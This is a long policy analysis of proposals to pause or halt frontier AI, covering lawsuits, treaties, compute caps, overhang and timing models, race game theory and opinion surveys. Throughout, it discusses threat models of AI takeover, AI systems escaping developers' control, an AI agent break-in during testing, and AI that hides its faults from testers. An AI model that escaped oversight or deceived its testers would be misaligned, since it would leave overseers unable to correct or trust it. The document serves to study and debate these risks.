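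The statement in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) gives one sentence to experts' warnings of an existential threat. The signatories then list harms they say are already happening: mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs, and the concentration of wealth and power. They do not mention a takeover, and come closest when they demand a ban on systems nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.

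MIRI would leave today's AI running, but these groups want companies to stop deploying and selling frontier models as well as developing them, and want investors to stop funding them. This follows from their concern with harms such as fraud, which people can commit using models already on the market. They define frontier AI by its potential for severe or widespread harm and set no threshold for training size, so a regulator would have to decide which products to withdraw.

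The moratorium would end when five conditions were met. Independent assessors would certify models, companies would publish what they spend on safety and which tests they failed, and executives would face criminal liability for harm. Governments would also impose strict controls in sectors such as health and finance. The fifth condition is the ban on uncontrollable systems, which would presumably stay in force after the rest of the halt ended.

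At the British AI safety summit in 2023, another group of civil society organisations had asked only for regulation that put well-established harms first, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. The two groups of signatories may not overlap much. But in 2023 many critics of AI companies treated talk of catastrophe as a distraction, and by 2026 some critics were citing catastrophe as one more reason for a halt.

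### The lawsuit against five developers

The takeover argument is much more prominent in a suit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, begins with the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs then describe a "runaway process" in which AI becomes superhumanly powerful and impossible to control, and could kill everyone. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they also fear a permanent loss of control.

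Most of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such remarks show that the executives took the danger seriously, but are poor evidence of how large it is.

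The legal claim is more ordinary than the story around it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law:

- AI systems that recursively improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
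- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. To sue under this law, a private group must have lost money or property, and the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to AI's dangers. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

A judge could therefore rule against the companies without deciding how likely a takeover is. The hacking claim looks strongest because hacking is plainly illegal, while no statute in force forbids building AGI. But a judge who accepted only that claim might order better containment instead of a freeze.

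The freeze the plaintiffs want would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into stronger ones. People could keep using today's models. The court would need some way to measure capability, and developers outside the case, including Chinese ones, could keep building stronger systems.

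Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) puts bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, so even these plaintiffs lead with misuse when they address the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same break-in four days later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further, dismissing "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calling the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models carelessly. It seeks penalties and court orders against one company.

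Lawsuits might slow AI even if no judge orders a freeze. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that Florida asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, a spokesperson said. But another suit accuses four developers, all also defendants in the nonprofits' case, of illegally agreeing to slow down.

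### Can such a coalition agree on a halt?

People can support the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in 2021 that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its distant ones should seek such agreements. One example is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI. Another, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, laments what AI may do to childhood, faith and democracy, and asks for the same ban on superintelligence as the 2025 statement, with the same two conditions for lifting it.

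People agree most easily to halt something that doesn't exist yet. Agreement is harder when the halt would affect products people use, and hardest when someone has to decide that the halt is over.

| Reason for the halt | What has to stop | Could today's models stay in use? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Training of stronger AI | Mostly | Proof that people can control it |
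| Gradual disempowerment | AI replacing people in important roles | With lasting limits | Perhaps nothing |
| Misuse | Public access to dangerous skills | With safeguards | Better defences |
| War | Racing between states | Yes | Trust between the rivals |
| Concentration of power | AI armies and police under one person's control | Mostly | Legal checks that work |
| Unemployment | Rapid replacement of workers | With limits | Another source of income |
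| Lack of consent | Risks nobody has authorised | If the public agrees | A legitimate decision |
| AI suffering | Systems that might be conscious | Depends on the theory | A reliable test for suffering |

These endings give opponents a way to split the coalition. If a government offered union jobs and cheaper electricity, many supporters of S.4214 would have most of what they wanted. People who fear a takeover would then have to defend the halt with fewer allies, even though AI would be no safer. Conversely, if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, people who worry about jobs or concentrated power would have just as much reason to keep it banned.

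The allies also disagree about whom to trust. When AI executives called for a slower pace in September, Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future replied that the public should believe them about the danger but not let them regulate themselves. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she asked for strict regulation that would also hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done. A pause run by the companies would not satisfy her, though it might satisfy someone who cared only about speed.

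The coalition could avoid some of these disputes by asking for several halts, each with its own condition for ending. A deal on electricity bills would then let data centre construction restart without also permitting superintelligence. Sanders has in effect done this already by proposing separate bills for data centres and superintelligence.

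## Whether a halt would reduce the danger

Even if takeover is a real danger and governments can maintain a halt for years, the halt helps only if people are safer when it ends than they would have been without it. This is the Useful delay premise. Some critics think the time would be wasted. Others think a halt would make things worse, because the means of building a dangerous AI would keep improving while safety researchers had nothing new to study.

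### What piles up while training stops

The results of a training run depend on how many chips the developer has and how well it uses them. If governments stopped only large training runs, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers could jump straight to a model they would otherwise have reached in stages. Critics call this build-up of chips and methods an overhang.

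*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, assumes that the stock of AI chips doubles every six months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At these rates, in two years there would be 16 times as many chips and methods would be eight times as efficient. Together they would allow a training run with 128 times the effective compute of today's, which is seven doublings, or one every 3.4 months.

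| What stops for two years | Chips afterwards | Efficiency afterwards | Largest possible run, compared with today's | Delay in reaching a 128-fold run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 times | 8 times | 128 times | None |
| Training | 16 times | 8 times | 128 times | The length of one training run |
| Training and chip production | Unchanged | 8 times | 8 times | 14 months |
| Training, chip production and research | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 24 months |

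A two-year pause on training alone would delay the 128-fold model by only the few months it takes to train. Stopping chip production as well would delay it by 14 months, because developers would still need four doublings when they restarted.

Whether the leap is worse than a steady climb depends on what people learn along the way. If nobody can tell when the danger line is near, one leap is no riskier than seven doublings. The chance of crossing the line is 53% either way, on the earlier assumption that it could lie anywhere in the next four tenfold increases. If Christiano is right that developers learn from each model how to handle the next, the leap is worse, because the pause removes the models in between.

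Governments could end the pause gradually. If they let the cap double every six months, developers would need three and a half years to use up the build-up. But officials would have to keep enforcing the cap while companies held 16 times as many chips. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, so the build-up would probably be smaller than in the table. In Gan's scenario, half of a developer's compute normally goes into making models more capable.

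Gan shows that spare chips can even help. If compute quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the freed compute for safety research. This works only while a regulator holds the developer to the old pace. Otherwise, the developer could use the same chips to develop AI faster.

A pause also gets harder to keep the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two rival powers, one six months behind the other, that both stop. If the one behind secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years of chip growth it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have about half as long to notice and respond. Gan also estimates how much monitoring each side would pay for, and in his example the agreement stops being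 worth keeping in month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. His payoffs are assumptions, but a pause does become more fragile as chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than either figure. Freezing the chip supply would prevent this weakening, which is a good reason for the production limits in MIRI's draft.

### A takeover that needs little hardware

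A freeze on chips would not stop an AI that needs very few of them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent but that some other kind of AI will. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a largely uniform learning algorithm. People with the same basic brain design as their ancestors on the savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes guesses that if researchers worked out a similar algorithm, they could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. He estimates that it might then take between zero and 30 person-years of work to get from the first version that impressed anyone to superintelligence.

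He expects such training to use less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. One of the largest of those, Google's PaLM, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousandth of that is a quarter of the level at which MIRI's inspectors would get involved, and one H100 at peak speed could do that much computation in about four weeks. MIRI's draft wouldn't require someone with only one H100 to register it.

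The more sudden a takeover someone expects, and the less computing power they think it would need, the less protection they should expect from a compute cap. In the old version of the story, a small team in a basement builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to unstoppable within weeks. A cap would miss that team completely. It works best against an AI that emerges from enormous training runs in a few known buildings, and developers of that kind of AI are more likely to see trouble coming.

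Byrnes expects that once somebody publishes the method, tens of thousands of people and groups will be able to use it. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers trying to replace those models, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.

Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a clumsy version of any new method to come first and to need a great deal of hardware. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Another commenter added that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain must consist of many parts that were useful one at a time. Byrnes answered that the parts might do nothing impressive until nearly all of them are in place. A third commenter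 compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, where the copy may not run until the last piece goes in.

If Greenblatt is right, a cap would restrict the new method while it was still inefficient, delaying its use until researchers made it more efficient. But hardware keeps getting cheaper. According to a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. MIRI's inspectors would still have to approve a run of that size.

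Whether a cap would work also depends on how different the new method is from current AI. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) points out that the history of language models already includes several new ideas, such as the transformer in 2017 and long reasoning in 2024. An invention like long reasoning would probably build on language models and need their hardware, so a cap would still limit it. Byrnes has in mind a method much further from current AI.

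A research ban would provide nearly all the protection against the route Byrnes describes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that compute caps alone would not slow new methods much, and the researchers in Byrnes's scenario mostly use toy models anyway. Suppose the missing idea needs another 10,000 person-years of groundwork and 1,000 people are working on it, so they would take ten years. If a ban made half of them stop, the rest would take 20 years, and if it made nine in ten stop, a century. A ban on publishing could slow them further, because they couldn't build on each other's results. But once the idea existed, ten people could do the last 30 person-years of work in Byrnes's scenario in three years without attracting attention. The ban therefore has to succeed before anyone knows which research is dangerous. Byrnes calls it "a hell of an ask"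 to regulate people who play with toy models and post the results online.

### Could researchers learn to control AI during a halt?

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do good, held a week-long debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models, wrote the best-known essay against a pause, *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thought that much early work on alignment, done before capable models existed to test it on, had misled the field. Her examples included the comparison between training and evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares still use, and the idea that AIs will rigidly maximise some goal. She expected a pause to bring another such period, a "winter" in which plausible but false theories would become orthodox because nobody could run the experiments to disprove them.

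In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI shared David Manheim's view that the world needed an agreement among countries and international companies to pause large training runs.

Belrose and Yudkowsky reach different conclusions, but both think the field struggles to tell real progress from apparent progress. Belrose would solve this by testing ideas on increasingly strong models. Yudkowsky expects the ideas to pass those tests and then fail on the first model that could take over.

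Belrose's objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because a pause then would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study. If development halted today, they would have agents like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. They could spend years studying why those agents behaved as they did and whether a fix for one model works on another, without needing a larger training run. Amodei similarly says that slowing down is useful now but would not have been in 2023.

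A halt could still hinder safety research. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would stop researchers from retraining the largest models extensively to see which methods make them honest. They also couldn't build a stronger model to check that a fix still worked. Barnett and Scher suggest that a long moratorium might include one international project that develops advanced AI slowly and cautiously, but they write that the question of what to do during a moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future". That is a weak answer, because the case for a halt depends on what people do during it.

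Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that whether a delay can reduce the danger enough depends heavily on how productive safety research is. His scenario takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, taking 18 months to go from automated programming to AI that outclasses top experts. A regulator wants to keep the risk below a monthly ceiling but lets development finish no more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no schedule could meet both limits. Gan stresses that nobody has measured this productivity.

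His model also includes the harm that AI systems already in use can cause for as long as they run. This danger continues during a training halt, though it falls as researchers learn. A halt that froze training but left unreliable agents at work throughout the economy would depend even more on safety research.

### The price of waiting

Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* supplied much of the argument for caution, has since made the most detailed case against a long delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive will die of something. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that with a safe superintelligence they would have about 1,400, because medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching at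 once is then better than never launching if:

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. But waiting may be better still, because safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom works out the best launch date by adding the years people can expect to live before launch to the years they can expect afterwards:

chance of surviving until launch × chance that the launch goes well × 1,400

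With each year of waiting, more people die before the wait ends, but the odds improve for the rest. The table gives some of his results. The column on acceptable risk follows from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
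| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Under Bostrom's assumptions, slow safety research can favour an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the starting risk is 10%, the figure MIRI's treaty team uses, the best wait is about a year and a half when research halves the risk each year, and zero when research cuts it by a tenth each year. If the starting risk is 95%, which is closer to what MIRI's leaders believe, the best wait at the slower rate is more than 15 years. So even under these assumptions, someone as worried as Yudkowsky should want a long halt.

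The acceptable risk of an immediate launch depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could equally be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Oddly, it would then be acceptable under the formula to kill 96% of people with certainty so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years.

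Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now. In the discussion of the paper, one critic objected that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the view was only one part of a reasonable ethics, and that voters and governments also care mainly about people alive today. The critic answered that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive lived out their lives happily.

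The best wait can be much longer if only humanity's survival counts. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, it is best to wait until another year of safety research would reduce the AI risk by no more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If that chance is one in 1,000 a year, the AI risk starts at 20%, and research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with Bostrom's eight months.

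Jan Kulveit objected that many people care about their children's lives, or about the world not ending, in ways Bostrom's calculation ignores. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, thought most people would refuse to risk dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance of living to 1,000, though he offered no survey. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent to the risk first. Bostrom's analysis suggests that answers would vary, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

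In another version of his model, Bostrom finds that in many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause before releasing it widely. He assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have an AGI, because they can test the real system and use its help. He supposes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows. If developers do no further safety work before AGI, the best pause lasts about four months if the starting risk is 5% and 1.3 years if it is 20%.

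People who fear a sudden takeover have reason to object that this model puts all the danger at launch. It assumes that developers can keep the finished AGI in a laboratory for a year at no risk, and that the AGI never hides its faults when they test it. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any release. If a system can escape or deceive its testers, it may already be too dangerous to have by the time it is most useful to study.

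The harm from waiting can also change. Barnett and Scher would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine during a moratorium. If such programs cut death rates sharply, a longer pause could be justified. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which ordinary mortality falls as far as a superintelligence would have reduced it. The best pause at a 50% risk then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3.

### Could a pause become permanent?

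Some moratoriums end within a few years, while others last for decades. Biologists lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments within about a year, and the American government ended its 2014 pause on funding some risky virus experiments after three years. But in 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their most dangerous waste, which it still hadn't done nearly fifty years later. A halt that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe would also depend on a condition that might go unmet for decades, which was Matthew Barnett's worry in the 2023 debate.

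Bostrom adds that people may keep putting off a frightening step even when they mean to take it, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each generation of leaders might have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally end the delay, because a leading company that pauses alone can wait only until a rival catches up. A well-enforced global ban would remove that pressure.

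Governments could make a halt expire unless they renewed it every few years. That would protect against forgetting to end it, but someone who thinks a takeover is final would worry more about a renewal vote failing at a bad time. The two sides fear different permanent losses. PauseAI would accept a permanent pause to avoid extinction. But if safe superintelligence is achievable, a permanent pause would give up everything Bostrom hopes to gain from it, including help against other threats to civilisation.

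### When a halt helps, harms or changes little

Under the earlier formula, the risk with a halt depends heavily on the rate of safety progress. Suppose the risk is 20% without a halt, and 25% if a five-year halt collapses and developers rush to use the chips they have stockpiled. The table excludes the danger of war over enforcement.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Risk after a five-year halt that holds | Chance of holding needed to break even |
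|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 84% |
| 10% | 12% | 38% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 21% |

The figures are illustrative, but they show which factors governments could influence. If governments limited chip production as well as training, a collapse of the halt would do less damage, and even a fragile halt could be worth trying. If safety researchers kept their access to the strongest existing models and got a share of the idle chips, the halt would need less luck to reduce the danger.

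A halt changes little if it stops only training and ends on a fixed date, or if the danger comes from models already in use or from a new method that needs little computing power. It is likely to do harm if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, or if it ends all at once after years of stockpiling. Bostrom also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A halt at GPT-4 might have had that effect.

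## Which premises each proposal needs

People who doubt parts of the takeover argument can still have good reasons to support some kind of halt. In the table, "needed" means the proposal would be pointless if the premise were false, or a much milder measure would work as well. "Helpful" means the premise strengthens the case, but other reasons could be enough. "Not needed" means the proposal makes as much sense without the premise. The low cap is a limit like 10²⁴ FLOP, whoever imposes it. The UK bill is ControlAI's draft.

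| Proposal | Reach | Misalignment | Speed | No recovery | Hidden threshold | Race | Enforceability | Useful delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Needed | Helpful | Needed |
| Cap far below the frontier | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| MIRI's treaty | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
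| PauseAI's pause | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Conditional treaty | Needed | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2025 statement | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |
| UK bill | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |
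| US bill | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Needed |

MIRI's treaty needs seven of the eight premises, and none of the proposals needs Speed. The 2025 statement doesn't strictly need any of them, because any one of several worries is reason enough to sign. That helps explain its odd mixture of signatories. One signatory, Steve Bannon, has also joined Bernie Sanders in opposing data centres, according to Axios.

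### Cells that people could dispute

The conditional treaty does not need the Speed or Hidden threshold premises. Both count against it, because governments would have to see the danger coming and have time to act.

PauseAI would accept a pause that never ended, so its proposal doesn't depend on safety research succeeding. Scher and colleagues would also keep their halt for as long as necessary, but they admit that it may not last. They imagine world leaders having to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement and the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If a halt is likely to fail eventually, people have to learn something useful before it does.

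The American bill needs Useful delay only for its temporary pause. Sanders's office gave a similar reason for his data centre moratorium, which it said would "give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Neither national bill depends on the Race premise, and a national ban would protect people better if Race were false. The sponsors' calls for a worldwide ban, however, depend on Race.

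ControlAI's draft needs the misalignment premise only for its rule that alignment research is no defence. A company would also threaten British security if it owned a perfectly obedient machine that could defeat the police and the army.

### If the loss of control were slow but permanent

If people lost control of AI over twenty years and never regained it, the Speed premise would be false and the No recovery premise would be true. Every proposal in the table would still have some justification, but governments could take longer to work out the details than MIRI's 120-day deadline for finding chips allows.

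Scher and colleagues warned of a "point of no return" when they announced their agreement, and that point could arrive in a week or in a generation. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the possibility of AI staying near human level for decades shouldn't settle whether to pause. Even if that is right, someone who expects a slow transition can reasonably prefer the conditional treaty to PauseAI's immediate stop.

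Whether a slow loss of control supports MIRI's treaty depends on which models would cause it. If people would hand over control only to systems better than today's, a limit on training would prevent the loss. But companies and ministries might already be able to hand most decisions to the agents of late 2026. MIRI's treaty would not prevent this, because members could keep running existing models. Preventing it would take limits on the use of AI in government, business and the armed forces, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid because controls on use would be more invasive.

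Besides takeover, their paper warns of permanent authoritarian rule. They write that humanity could probably survive wars, terrorism and extreme concentrations of power, and describe AI takeover as more irreversible. But people might survive permanent authoritarian rule and still never recover their freedom.

### If tests could show the danger line

If tests could show well in advance which training run would be dangerous, the main reason for a very low cap would disappear. Suppose researchers knew that danger began at ten times today's largest run, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Governments could then set the cap at 5 × 10²⁵, which would allow for two years of methods improving tenfold each year. This cap would be fifty times MIRI's limit, and governments could lower it as methods improved further.

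Scher and colleagues give other reasons for not waiting, such as the spread of AI chips and the chance that governments will build secret data centres. These are good reasons to start counting and monitoring chips now, but not for developers to stop training models that everybody knows are safe.

The conditional treaty would gain a reliable trigger, because AI safety institutes could order a pause when a planned training run came close to the threshold. PauseAI would lose its strongest reason for stopping immediately, though it could still insist on democratic control before anyone crossed the threshold.

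### If powerful AI did what its makers wanted

The case for a very low cap also depends on the misalignment premise. If a developer unknowingly trained an overpowering but obedient AI, the AI would harm nobody until someone gave it a harmful order. Laws, guards and good security could help prevent that order.

The remaining dangers would come from what people did with the AI. Barnett and Scher compared a halt with three other strategies. In a US National Project, the American government would race to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies develop AI with little government intervention. Under Threat of Sabotage, rival states would slow each other's AI development by threatening to sabotage it.

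Barnett and Scher rated each strategy on the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and a lasting bad regime. They rated the halt medium risk for a bad regime and low risk for everything else. They rated the national project high risk for everything except misuse, Light-Touch high risk for loss of control and misuse, and Threat of Sabotage high risk for war. Even if loss of control is left out, the halt rated no worse than any other strategy on each remaining risk.

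Someone who doubts misalignment could accept Barnett and Scher's ratings and still prefer a halt. But the ratings are for a halt that works, and they reflect the judgement of two researchers who already favoured one. Barnett and Scher also say that a halt would be difficult to implement, would slow AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

Without the premise that superintelligence would probably be misaligned, these proposals would also lose an important argument for cooperation, which is that nobody wins a race to build it. If superintelligence obeyed its makers, somebody could win, and American and Chinese leaders would each have a strong reason to make sure the other side didn't. They would still share an interest in avoiding war, but it would be harder to persuade them to stop racing.

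### If nobody could enforce a halt

The need for enforcement depends partly on how much governments fear losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The seven researchers, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They measure the harm from catastrophe, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

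A simplified version with two equal rivals shows the pattern. Suppose the winner takes everything, and a state that pauses while its rival races still has a one-in-five chance of winning, safely. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect:

0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

When C is above 1.5, breaking a pause that both states are keeping is worth less than 0.5, so neither state gains by doing it. If the rival is already racing, joining in is worth 0.425 − 0.15 × C and pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12 × C, so pausing is better only when C is above 7.5.

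If leaders put the cost below 1.5, each has a reason to race even after signing an agreement. Above 7.5, each would pause even if the other didn't, so the pause would need no inspectors. Inspections matter most between 1.5 and 7.5, where each would rather pause if they could be sure that the other had.

The misalignment premise matters here too. If racing carried only a 2% risk of catastrophe, C would have to be almost 18, instead of 1.5, before a shared pause could hold. Certainty about Reach can also make a halt harder to achieve, since Roussel and colleagues found that states confident they could build superintelligence were more inclined to race, while moderate doubt made pausing sensible in more cases. They think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing as more people take the danger seriously. Their model leaves out companies, allies and misunderstandings,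 any of which could break a pause that suited both governments.

MIRI's treaty would work poorly without enforcement because members that kept their word would fall behind those that cheated. An unenforced low cap would have the same weakness. The conditional treaty could be useful even without enforcement, as an agreed list of warning signs that an institute could use to put pressure on a company.

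The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement would lose the least. Their organisers couldn't enforce anything and could only try to change how leaders and the public saw the danger. In the model, raising leaders' estimate of C can be enough to change what states do. The two national bills would still serve some purpose, since courts could enforce them at home and other countries might copy them.

### What MIRI's researchers say they assume

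Barnett and Scher end their paper with a list of beliefs that, if substantially wrong, would change their plans. The first is that countries can agree on a long halt and have the technical means to enforce it. They also assume that superhuman AI is possible, that aligning it is hard, and that catastrophic systems are years to decades away.

MIRI's assumption about speed is weaker than the Speed premise. It expects AI to go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, possibly much faster. A decade would be enough time for governments to pass several laws, so Speed is only "helpful" in MIRI's row.

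The table leaves out some of their assumptions. They think defences will often fail to keep up with attacks that use AI, especially biological ones. They also expect the American and Chinese governments to take advanced AI seriously eventually, and think China might threaten war if the United States tried to use advanced AI to dominate the world.

The list doesn't include an unknown danger threshold, but Scher and colleagues give it as their first reason for not waiting. They also disagree with the AI companies about how to use the time. OpenAI once had a team working towards automated alignment research, and Anthropic still has one, so some people argue that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment or untrustworthy, while stronger ones would be more dangerous. If they are wrong, a pause of a few months at the right moment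 might achieve as much as a halt lasting decades.

They also write that "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment", for reasons such as instability between states, mass unemployment and misuse. They suggest that world leaders might require progress on such problems before lifting the restrictions, which would give these supporters a reason to keep backing the halt.

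That is fair for halts in general, but less so for MIRI's. Someone worried about unemployment has little reason to want training compute capped at a twentieth of GPT-4's. They might find it easier to support Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, because governments could build the means to stop AI without first agreeing on how dangerous it is.

### Do people's beliefs predict support for a halt?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured perceived risk by averaging answers to four questions about whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations. After adjusting for age, politics and trust, each additional standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) of perceived risk was associated with 0.49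 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans.

The combined measure can't show how much the fear of extinction matters by itself. But on average, people slightly doubted that AI would cause extinction (3.86 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral) and still leaned towards banning AI smarter than humans (4.66).

A measure close to Enforceability also predicted support. Bullock and colleagues combined people's trust in governments with their belief that governments have the power to regulate AI. People who scored higher on this measure were somewhat more likely to support both slowing AI and banning advanced forms of it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 71% of people in the same survey supported government regulation to slow AI.

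In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people were more likely to support a pause if they expected AI to cause extinction within 50 years, worried about AI, or expected it to do more harm than good. About 22% thought extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely, while 51% supported a pause. Even if all of that 22% were supporters, more than half of supporters didn't think extinction within 50 years was even moderately likely.

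In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts when people should build AGI. Those who answered "never" mostly disagreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, rating the statement 1.8 out of 5 on average, while those who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4. Their disagreement is closely related to No recovery, since an AI that people can always turn off can't take permanent control.

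Field's sample was small, and only about 10% of the people he wrote to took part. He also gave participants short readings, some of them arguments that AI was dangerous, and their views barely changed. Opinions about AI risk and about when to build AGI may both come from a broader outlook, so changing one belief might not change support for a halt.

None of these studies measured how quickly people expected a takeover to happen, so they can't show whether belief in Speed makes anyone more likely to support a halt.

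### When a bill goes further than its sponsors' reasons

A proposal can need stronger premises than its supporters state. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wanted to ban those "too powerful to control". But the American bill would also permanently ban a superintelligence that people could control, which these reasons don't support.

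A permanent ban makes sense if nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence, or if it would be unacceptable even under human control. Sanders may well hold the second view, since he said that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", an objection that would apply even if the AI obeyed its owners perfectly.

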